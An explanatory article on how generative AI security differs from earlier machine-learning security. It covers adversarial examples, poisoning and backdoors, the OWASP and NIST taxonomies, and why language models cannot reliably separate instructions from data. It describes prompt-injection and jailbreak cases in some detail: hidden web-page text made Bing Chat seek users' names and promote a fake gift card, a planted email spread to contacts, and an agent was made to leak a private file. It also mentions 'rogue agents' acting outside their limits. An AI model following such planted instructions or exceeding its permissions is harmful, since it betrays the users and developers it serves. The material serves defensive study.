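# Generative AI security: how its risks differ from those of earlier machine-learning systems

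## What did machine-learning security cover before ChatGPT?

Generative AI security is the study of attacks on, through and by computer models that produce text, images and code. It became a separate research agenda after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, in November 2022. Research on machine-learning security is older. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count a 2004 attack on a spam filter among the field's early problems, and by the time ChatGPT appeared researchers had written thousands of papers on how to fool, corrupt or copy machine-learning systems. Anyone claiming that generative models bring new risks has to compare those risks with the ones this earlier work covered.

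### Models, training and prompts

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software sets these numbers by running the model on many examples, measuring the error of each output with a formula called the loss, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The developer then freezes the parameters and deploys the model on new inputs.

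*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive from generative systems. A predictive model outputs a label or a number, such as "spam" or the likely price of a house. A generative model produces new content. Most predictive models learn only a decision boundary, the line that divides inputs with one label from inputs with another. An attacker can try to change an input so that it crosses that line, move the line during training, or learn something from where it lies.

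A large language model (LLM) is a generative model trained mostly to continue text from very large collections. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. The model takes a prompt, which is all the text it receives at once, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" should get a high probability and "cheese" a tiny one. The surrounding software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A chatbot's prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and sometimes documents that the software has fetched.

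### Four families of attack

Security work starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Machine-learning researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can supply input to a system or influence it. For a predictive model, these points are mainly the training data, the inputs after deployment and the channel that returns the model's answers, although an attacker may also gain access to the code or the parameters.

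The best-known attack is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. NIST calls this family of attacks evasion. The attacker acts after training and changes only the input. Researchers measure success by the share of altered inputs that the model mislabels, or they report the model's accuracy on those inputs.

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, by adding or changing training examples. Some attackers want to make the model useless, so they measure success by how far its accuracy on ordinary test data falls. Others need only one particular input to get a wrong label. A third kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small coloured square on a road sign. For backdoors, researchers report both the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen label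 and the accuracy on inputs without it, which should stay high so that nobody notices the attack. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which someone who has a record, such as a patient's file, tries to find out whether it was in a model's training set. If the training records came from a clinic for one disease, learning that the file was among them reveals the patient's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to fit their training records more closely than other records, and the difference shows in the confidence of their outputs. Researchers can test an attack on an equal mix of members and non-members and count the correct guesses, where random guessing would score 50%. A stricter measure is how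 many members the attacker can identify while wrongly identifying very few non-members as members.

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. If a company sells access to a classifier but keeps its parameters secret, an attacker can send it many inputs, collect the outputs and train a substitute on the pairs. Researchers usually judge an attack by how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs and how many queries the attack took. Some attackers want only partial information, such as the model's architecture.

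### One problem worked through: 8/255

Adversarial examples on small images became the field's standard exercise. The usual data set is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them aeroplanes, cats, horses and ships. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, give the general condition for a successful attack. With the limit that they use for CIFAR-10, it reads:

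arg max f(x + δ) ≠ y,  with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here x is the original image, a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of three colours in each pixel, and y is its correct label. The classifier f returns a score for each of the ten classes, and "arg max" picks the class with the highest score as the label. The attacker's alteration is δ (delta), a list of 3,072 small changes, and δᵢ is any one of them. Image files store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label and no change exceeds the limit.

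Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a model of useful size, so testers attack each image with the strongest attacks they have and count the images on which every attack fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Croce and colleagues use a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, running each one only on the images where the earlier ones failed.

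Most of these attacks use gradients. A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter or pixel value changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, whereas these attacks keep the parameters fixed and adjust the image to raise it. After each step, the attack trims any change that exceeds the limit.

An ordinary classifier has almost no resistance to such attacks. RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists one with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. The main defence, adversarial training, includes attacked images in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) expressed it as a problem with two layers. The attacker looks for the permitted change δ that causes the largest loss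 L(θ, x + δ, y), and training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of that largest loss over the data. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under their strongest attack. They called this "still far from satisfactory", but concluded that secure neural networks were within reach.

### Well defined, and still unsolved

This problem was unusually well defined by the standards of computer security. As Rando and colleagues point out, the attacker had a clear goal (a wrong label) and a numerical limit, the target was fairly simple, and success was measured by accuracy on a test set. Laboratories could therefore compare defences without arguing about what counted as success. Most of these advantages disappeared with language models, because no formula defines a "harmful" answer.

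But progress was slow. The best score on the leaderboard was 66.56% in March 2021 and had reached about 71% when *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74%. Attention moved to language models between those two results, when the best defence still failed on roughly three in ten test images from a dataset that researchers themselves call a toy. The score has risen little since 2024. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so attacks change a right label to a wrong one for about 18 in every hundred images.

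Many defences only looked strong. Some obfuscated their gradients, which made the gradients useless to an attacker but left the underlying weakness in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven of them. Attackers could study a finished defence and design new attacks against it, so defenders had to withstand attacks that nobody had yet invented.

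Making a model robust also tends to lower its accuracy and takes more computing power. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary model, which labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. The robust models were 12 percentage points less accurate on average, and even the ten most robust were nearly 6 points behind. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a common form of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. They also fitted curves to the results of models of many sizes and estimated that matching human performance through scale alone would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics chips of the time.

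The same curves flatten near 90%, and people do no better. In a small test with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. For example, an altered picture of a horse might no longer look like a horse. The definition assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows, which is false for those images. Even this tidy problem was therefore misspecified, though that explains only the last ten points of the shortfall.

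### Did real attackers use these methods?

Another criticism was that this research had little to do with crime. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group of academic and industry researchers, made the fullest case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They argued that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning.

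Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector scored about 9,000 samples so close to its decision boundary that human experts had to sort them. They reported that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers had known for decades.

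The second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that all combine machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. The system uses deep learning mostly at the bottom, which few events reach. Because the system does not respond at once, a spammer may never learn which layer stopped a message, or that a model was involved. This makes it hard to carry out an attack that needs thousands of quick answers from one model.

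The last case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winning team was the last. This suggests that counting queries leaves out how long an attack takes, which also matters to criminals.

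Academic researchers seldom considered such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 dealt only with deep learning, and just three gave a cost in dollars. Even basic terms varied in meaning. In some papers a "black-box" attacker knew nothing about the target and had no similar data, while in others the attacker already had models for the same task.

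This evidence shows that crude methods worked against deployed detectors, which is enough to explain why companies spent their money elsewhere. It does not rule out that some attackers used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample also contains only pages near the decision boundary, so the experts would not have reviewed a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently classified it as harmless.

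There is also a case for studying attacks that nobody has yet seen in use. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst possible adversary, and a defence that survives it should also hold against weaker adversaries of the same kind. Later work has done little to settle the disagreement. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees with the critics, because outsiders cannot see the gradients of software that monitors networks for intruders, and such software is not designed to answer outsiders' queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients but acknowledges that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best.

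## How did a separate security agenda form after ChatGPT?

The attack at the centre of the new agenda uses ordinary text and requires no gradients. The software developer Simon Willison named it prompt injection in September 2022. An attacker writes text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. For example, a developer might build a translation service by instructing a model to translate whatever the user types. If someone types a new instruction, the model may carry it out instead of translating it. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a website as a command.

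OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and businesses soon began building language models into their products. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance for software developers, argued that adoption had outpaced security measures and that developers had no single place to read about the risks. By early 2024, OWASP, two government agencies and two groups of researchers had each published an account of those risks. The accounts differ in what they count as a security problem, so they also differ in how much of the subject appears new.

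### OWASP's lists

OWASP had long published "Top 10" lists of common software weaknesses. Steve Wilson, a software executive, wrote the first draft of a list for LLM applications over one weekend in spring 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls finding a fairly large body of research on AI security but very little organised research on LLMs. He used ChatGPT to summarise what he found and then to draft a list in the format of OWASP's list for web applications. OWASP approved the project in May, and more than 100 active contributors helped reduce over 45 proposed vulnerabilities to ten.

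Version 1.0 appeared in August 2023 and listed prompt injection first. The entries on training data poisoning and model theft carried over from research on predictive models. Supply chain vulnerabilities and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system, are familiar from ordinary software. The more unusual entries included "excessive agency", where an application gives a model more power to act than it should have, and "overreliance", where people trust a model's output too much.

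OWASP acknowledged that the list "shares DNA" with its others, and aimed to examine how conventional weaknesses behave in LLM applications. Wilson also told Infosecurity Magazine that these applications still contained traditional software weaknesses, which existing catalogues could record.

The ranking came from expert judgement. John Sotiropoulos, a core member of the project, explained that prompt injection came first because developers face it with any model and any use. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. The order reflected how widely a weakness might apply, not how often attackers had exploited it. Even so, the US Department of Health and Human Services cited a draft in a July 2023 advisory, before the first full version was released.

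In October 2023, OWASP revised its list, clarifying the definitions and adding a diagram of the risks in a typical application (*Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update*, 2023). Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the second full edition, labelled 2025, to November 2024. Its new entries included leaks of the developer's instructions and weaknesses in the numerical indexes that applications use to find relevant documents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. The third edition followed in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) reports that its contributors tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents.

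Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions, but other entries have changed rank considerably. Excessive agency rose from eighth in the 2023 edition to sixth in 2025 and third in 2026, as ordered in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Over the same editions, unsafe handling of a model's output fell from second to fifth and then tenth. Contributors evidently became more worried about what models can do when software lets them act, although the new method may explain part of the latest change.

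In December 2025, after more than a year of work and contributions from over 100 people, OWASP also announced a separate list for agents, which are generative models connected to tools to take actions such as sending email or running code (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, a summary by felipepenha, gives the last two entries as deceiving human operators into approving risky actions and "rogue agents" that act outside their set limits. Agents can go rogue in this way even without an attacker.

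### Government guidance and a workshop at Google

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security released *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023) on 15 May 2023, while OWASP's contributors were still drafting. The guidance was written for companies and public authorities considering the technology. The January 2025 revision sorts risks into those of proper use, misuse and attacks. It divides attacks into poisoning, privacy and evasion, the same categories researchers use for predictive models.

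On 27 June 2023 Google held a one-day workshop, organised jointly with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, give its three questions:

- How could attackers use generative AI?
- How should security measures change in response?
- Which current and emerging technologies deserve attention in designing countermeasures?

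The workshop's first question was how someone might use a model to attack other people. This was a change from research on predictive models, which had mainly been about attacks on the models themselves.

Barrett and colleagues separated two groups of risks. The first is attacks that generative models make easier or cheaper, such as phishing messages tailored to one person, faked video and malicious code. The second is "GenAI vulnerabilities", which they define as unexpected or unwanted behaviour that an adversary may be able to exploit. One example is hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that sound plausible. They cite an incident that involved no attacker, in which a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that included six invented cases.

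Barrett and colleagues draw their closest contrast between generative AI and earlier machine learning under the heading of unpredictability. An attacker can only try to make an image classifier choose the wrong label, but a language model takes its task from the prompt, so an attacker can change the task itself. Robustness is also harder to define. Barrett and colleagues point out that a user would expect consistent responses to "What is 6+7?" and to a question asking whether 6+7 is 13, but a model may not give them.

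The monograph is a good record of what specialists worried about in mid-2023. It is much less useful for judging how common or serious each risk was, because Barrett and colleagues reported the themes raised by speakers and panellists but did not rank or test them.

### Target, fool and tool

In February 2024 four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a simpler scheme in *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024). It sorts risks by whether the model is the target of an attack, a "fool" that causes harm unintentionally, or a tool that an attacker uses.

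The main threats to a model as a target are prompt injection and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Zhu and colleagues compare it to gaining full control of a locked smartphone. In their example of prompt injection, someone hid an instruction in a web page, and Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, began to output emojis after reading it. This was harmless, but the same method could have produced disinformation or abuse. Zhu and colleagues knew of no good solution to either threat beyond continued training on known jailbreaks. They advised developers not to let models spend money or disclose sensitive information until better defences existed.

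A model acts as a "fool" when people rely on it for something it does badly. It may leak private information from its training data or its prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest a crude rule that anyone who trains a model on secret data should assume someone can extract it. Programmers may also accept insecure code from a model because asking for code is so easy.

Attackers can use a model as a tool to help them write phishing messages, fake a video call from someone the victim knows, or produce malicious software. They can also target one model by using another to write jailbreaks for it.

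The three roles also overlap elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues discuss deliberate extraction of training data under "fool", although the person extracting it is attacking the model. The scheme is most useful for separating questions about responsibility. Developers can try to strengthen a model against attack, but the victim of a faked video call may never have used a generative model.

### Four claimed differences

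Zhu and colleagues also explicitly argued that generative AI needs new approaches to security. They claimed that it differs in four ways from earlier systems built for a single purpose, such as machine translation and object detection.

Zhu and colleagues call the first difference emergent threat vectors. During training, models acquire useful abilities that nobody deliberately designed. For instance, researchers discovered only after training language models at sufficient scale that the models could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A developer who cannot list everything a model can do will struggle to foresee how someone might attack it. Attackers may find an ability before the developer does, or put a known one to unexpected use. Zhu and colleagues compare this with PDF files, which became a way to deliver malicious software because the format lets people embed code.

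Generative systems also have a larger attack surface because they take in so much material written by strangers. During training, this includes web pages, demonstrations of tasks and feedback from users. After deployment, it includes users' messages, reference documents and the contents of websites. Checking all of this material is very difficult, and developers who want a model to stay up to date must keep training it on new data, which gives attackers continuing opportunities to poison it.

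Their third claim is that deep integrations give attackers a reason to target generative models, as a way to reach the systems connected to them. Developers use generative models to connect programs that previously could not work together, and they give models access to email, banking, customer support and other services. Zhu and colleagues say this access is often "unmediated", with nothing between the model and the connected system.

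The last difference is economic value. Investors have put large sums into uses such as healthcare and software engineering, where automation could be very profitable. Running a large model is also expensive, so companies favour tasks valuable enough to cover the cost. Zhu and colleagues conclude that many early and particularly insecure systems will handle valuable work, so attacks will cost victims more and attract more criminals.

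Zhu and colleagues support these four claims with examples and measured none of them, so the claims still need to be tested against later evidence. Emergent abilities are a property of the models, whereas integration and economic value depend on how companies choose to use them. Some companies had already connected older classifiers to valuable systems, as Facebook did for spam detection.

### NIST's two taxonomies

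The 2025 edition of the catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues allows a more exact comparison because it classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. It sorts attacks on predictive AI by three aims. Availability attacks stop other people from getting timely service, integrity attacks make the system produce results that suit the attacker, and privacy attacks extract restricted information about the training data or the model.

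All three aims also apply to generative AI, and Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, misuse. In misuse, the attacker deliberately gets around the system owner's technical restrictions, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. A spam filter has no equivalent, because it can only answer "spam" or "not spam" and its owner has no reason to forbid either answer.

The two taxonomies share several classes of attack, including data poisoning, backdoors, membership inference and model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. The index lists model extraction only for predictive AI, but the text says this attack also applies to generative AI and describes a case that recovered some parameters of commercial language models.

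The index lists some attack classes only for generative AI, including prompt injection, theft of the developer's instructions, extraction of training data and the compromise of connected resources. Some of these rely on what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, a capability absent from the predictive taxonomy. An attacker with this capability can change a document or web page that the system will later read. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the model reads malicious instructions while working for someone else and the attacker doesn't need to send the system a message.

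Some attacks with new labels, however, resemble older techniques. The generative index omits evasion, but the 2025 edition describes some methods of finding jailbreaks as similar to gradient attacks on predictive models. Vassilev and colleagues still listed evasion among the attacks that apply to generative AI in the 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024. The German guidance keeps evasion as a heading.

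That earlier edition already had separate taxonomies for predictive and generative AI and covered direct and indirect prompt injection. It also listed a fourth attacker aim, "abuse", which was specific to generative AI. This meant repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, such as promoting hate speech or writing malicious code. The 2025 definition of misuse is narrower because it requires the attacker to get round a restriction. The earlier definition seems to cover a criminal who writes malicious code with an unrestricted model, but the later one does not.

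The 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue added a section on the security of agents but still left out failures that involve no attacker. It therefore excludes the invented cases that the New York lawyer cited, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a security matter. The table shows which accounts cover failures without an attacker and which cover the use of models against other people.

| Account | How it sorts risks | Harm without an attacker? | Use of models against others? |
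|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, lists for LLM applications | Ten ranked risks | Yes | No separate entry |
| Alt and colleagues, 2025 version | Proper use, misuse, attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Barrett and colleagues | Attacks that use generative AI; vulnerabilities of generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Target, fool, tool | Yes | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 edition | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | No | Only if the attacker gets round a restriction |

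## Why can a language model not reliably separate instructions from data?

Prompt injection works because a language model takes its task from the prompt, and many prompts now include text written by people whom neither the developer nor the user has reason to trust.

### From three texts to one sequence

When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application fetches the page and adds it after the developer's description of the assistant's job and the user's request. It labels these parts with markers for system, user and tool text ("tool" covers material fetched from outside) and converts everything into a single sequence of tokens.

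The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, from one shared table. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer, the user or a stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the instructions also appeared in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

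Next comes attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the sequence. At each position, the model calculates a weight for every token so far and adds up their contents in proportion to the weights. At the point where the model is about to produce the next word of the summary, the sum is:

Σ αⱼvⱼ (developer and user) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (web page)

Here vⱼ stands for the content of token j and αⱼ for its weight. The weights in the second sum cannot all be zero, because the page would then have no influence on the summary. According to *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), the standard formula for the weights compares the contents of two tokens and has no term for where either came from. The calculation does not reserve the first sum for commands and the second for data. Whether a sentence on the page changes the model's task depends on what the model learned in training about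 similar text.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the markers have only a weak effect. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in five markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the numbers inside the model. Since the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool text. In four open models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool text. The paper concludes that style and markers affect the same internal feature, but style affects it more.

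Anyone can imitate the style of user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that a classifier rated least like user text and 70% in the group it rated most like it. The four models tested had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### Who is attacked and who is harmed

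In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the developer's application. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to answer posts about remote work. People soon got the bot to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work (Willison, 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*), which embarrassed the start-up.

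Indirect prompt injection usually harms the user whose assistant processes the attacker's web page, email or document. The user makes an ordinary request and may never see the planted text, but might receive a false summary or lose private information.

A jailbreak also usually comes from the user, but it targets the model's trained refusals rather than the application built on the model. The user gets what they wanted, and any harm tends to fall on other people. A jailbreak can work even if the prompt contains no developer instructions to override.

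Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in some cases. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more privileged part of the prompt, such as the developer's text. An attacker can also plant a jailbreak in a web page, which makes it part of an indirect injection.

### The demonstrations of 2023

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and were the first to demonstrate it systematically. Until then, they noted, researchers had assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They built a test application on OpenAI's models and gave it simulated search, email, an address book and a memory. In one test, a planted email made the assistant send the same text to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text to its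 memory, and the attack resumed in a new session when the user asked about the previous conversation.

Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could process the page a user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in comments in a page's code, which browsers do not display. Depending on the instructions, Bing Chat tried to find out the user's name, announced a free gift card that required an account check, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or left *The New York Times* out of its answers. In most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but it did not block similar text on a page.

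These experiments tested products from early 2023, and the Bing Chat tests used pages stored on the researchers' own computers so that no member of the public would come across them. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, although they wrote that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. A similar attack on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, worked much less well inside larger programs. The paper showed that a stranger could take control of someone else's session using only text, but its results can't be used to estimate how often a current assistant would fail.

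### Two injections side by side

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. The table compares SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, with an attack on an assistant.

| | Database | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes | A command to find the record for a given username | An instruction to summarise the page the user has open |
| The attacker writes | In the username field, a quotation mark that ends the username early, followed by a command to delete the table | On the page, a sentence asking for praise of a certain product |
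| The software joins these into | One string of SQL | One sequence of tokens |
| Result | The database runs both commands | The model may praise the product |

Programmers have a reliable answer to the attack on the database, called a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The application sends the typed text separately from the command, as a value. The database parses the command first, which fixes its structure, and only then inserts the value. It compares the value with the stored usernames and never searches it for commands, so the attacker's text is treated as a username that matches no one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this solution did not come from better recognition of malicious queries.

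Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can parse the command before it receives the value. English has no grammar that reliably marks which text is a command to the assistant. The same sentence, "Please forward this to Anna", is a command when a user types it to an assistant, a request to a human reader when it appears at the foot of an email, and a line of dialogue when it appears in a novel. The assistant has no parser that could distinguish these uses before the model processes the text.

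In 2022, Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would accept instructions and data separately. One OpenAI model already had a field for each, but text in the data field could still change its task. Separate fields achieve little if the software joins their contents into one sequence. A few days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought that separating instructions from data through "parameterized prompts" would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

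### The NCSC's objection to the comparison

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, accepts that the two attacks look alike, since data ends up acting as an instruction in both. His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

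David C thinks prompt injection differs from SQL injection because of the underlying technology. A database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that the system already has. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers who highlight the data in a prompt, or train a model to give instructions priority, are trying to impose a distinction on a technology that has none. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He worries that security staff who expect an equivalent fix will protect their systems badly.

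David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In conventional security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot repair a language model in this way. He recommends that they instead limit what a confused model can do, and perhaps not use one at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and he sees a risk of a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

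One step in his reasoning is weaker than his advice. Next-token prediction describes what a model outputs, and it does not rule out an internal distinction between kinds of text. Pant and colleagues looked for such a distinction in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a measure that is zero when two sets of internal representations have the same distribution. The difference between developers' instructions and user messages was 0.61 at the input, rose to 0.91 a quarter of the way through the model and fell to 0.76 near the output. Some of this may reflect subject and style, since people write instructions and chat messages differently. Still, the model does seem to form a partial distinction. This offers much less protection than a database's exact distinction, because an attacker can keep rewording the planted text until the model's distinction fails.

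### What strict separation would cost

A language model would be less useful if data could never influence its task. Part of its versatility comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a shop might paste in twenty old emails from customers, each followed by the name of the department that dealt with it, and then add a new email. The model can continue the pattern and name a department without being given a rule, so the old emails are data that also work as instructions. If training removed this effect from all data, the shop could no longer sort its emails this way. Users also supply documents because they want the model to follow the directions inside, such as the notes on how to complete a form.

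Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured a related trade-off. They gave models a main task and inserted a short extra question, either among the instructions or in the data. In one case, the main task was to judge whether a passage about a failed product launch was positive or negative, and the extra question asked for the name for a group of crows. A model should answer "murder" if the question is among its instructions, but it should only judge the tone if the question is part of the passage. They calculated two scores:

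separation = cases answered only among the instructions ÷ all cases answered among the instructions

utility = cases answered among the instructions ÷ all cases

The test had 9,160 cases and covered nine models. Without countermeasures, separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Within a family, the larger or newer model tended to do worse. Zverev and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to do both tasks because they are better at carrying out two at once.

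Further training raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The utility of one version of Llama-2 fell from 83.3% to 16.5%, so it ignored most of the extra questions even when they were legitimate instructions.

GPT-4 did not follow this pattern. With a carefully worded prompt, it reached 95.3% separation and 96.6% utility, though it had also helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. It still answered hundreds of questions that it should have treated as data. The utility score measures only whether a model answers a simple extra question, and Zverev and colleagues did not test learning from examples. Their results show that small models of 2024 lost utility when separation improved. They do not show whether this loss is avoidable.

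### Today's architecture, or any system?

Pant and colleagues make the most formal case that the fault lies in today's architecture. Imagine a classifier that must decide from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If each source supplies half of the text, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is:

error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best classifier would get 5% of cases wrong. Pant and colleagues add that a single request can be expressed in a practically unlimited number of equivalent ways, including paraphrases, translations and odd spellings, while training can cover only a finite number. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can prevent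 prompt injection perfectly.

Pant and colleagues exempt from this conclusion models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, models whose attention blocks untrusted text from control decisions, and systems in which other software makes those decisions. Researchers have begun to try such changes. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, so that a word has different numbers in a document than in an instruction. *Origin Is All You Need* proposes labeling each token with its source and preserving that label through the model. Pant and colleagues compare the problem to buffer overflows, an older attack in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code because data and code sit in the same memory. Containing those attacks took about three decades and changes to hardware, operating systems and programming languages.

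The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. It shows that training cannot guarantee safety, not that every trained model will fail. The theorem also concerns control decisions that change when someone rephrases or re-encodes a request without altering its meaning. Its rule against such changes still lets a decision depend on what untrusted text means, so an instruction planted in plain English might work without breaking the rule. A simpler argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) avoids this gap. If a system uses content alone to decide what counts as a command, whoever writes the content can influence the decision. Reliable authorisation therefore needs an unforgeable record of where the content came from.

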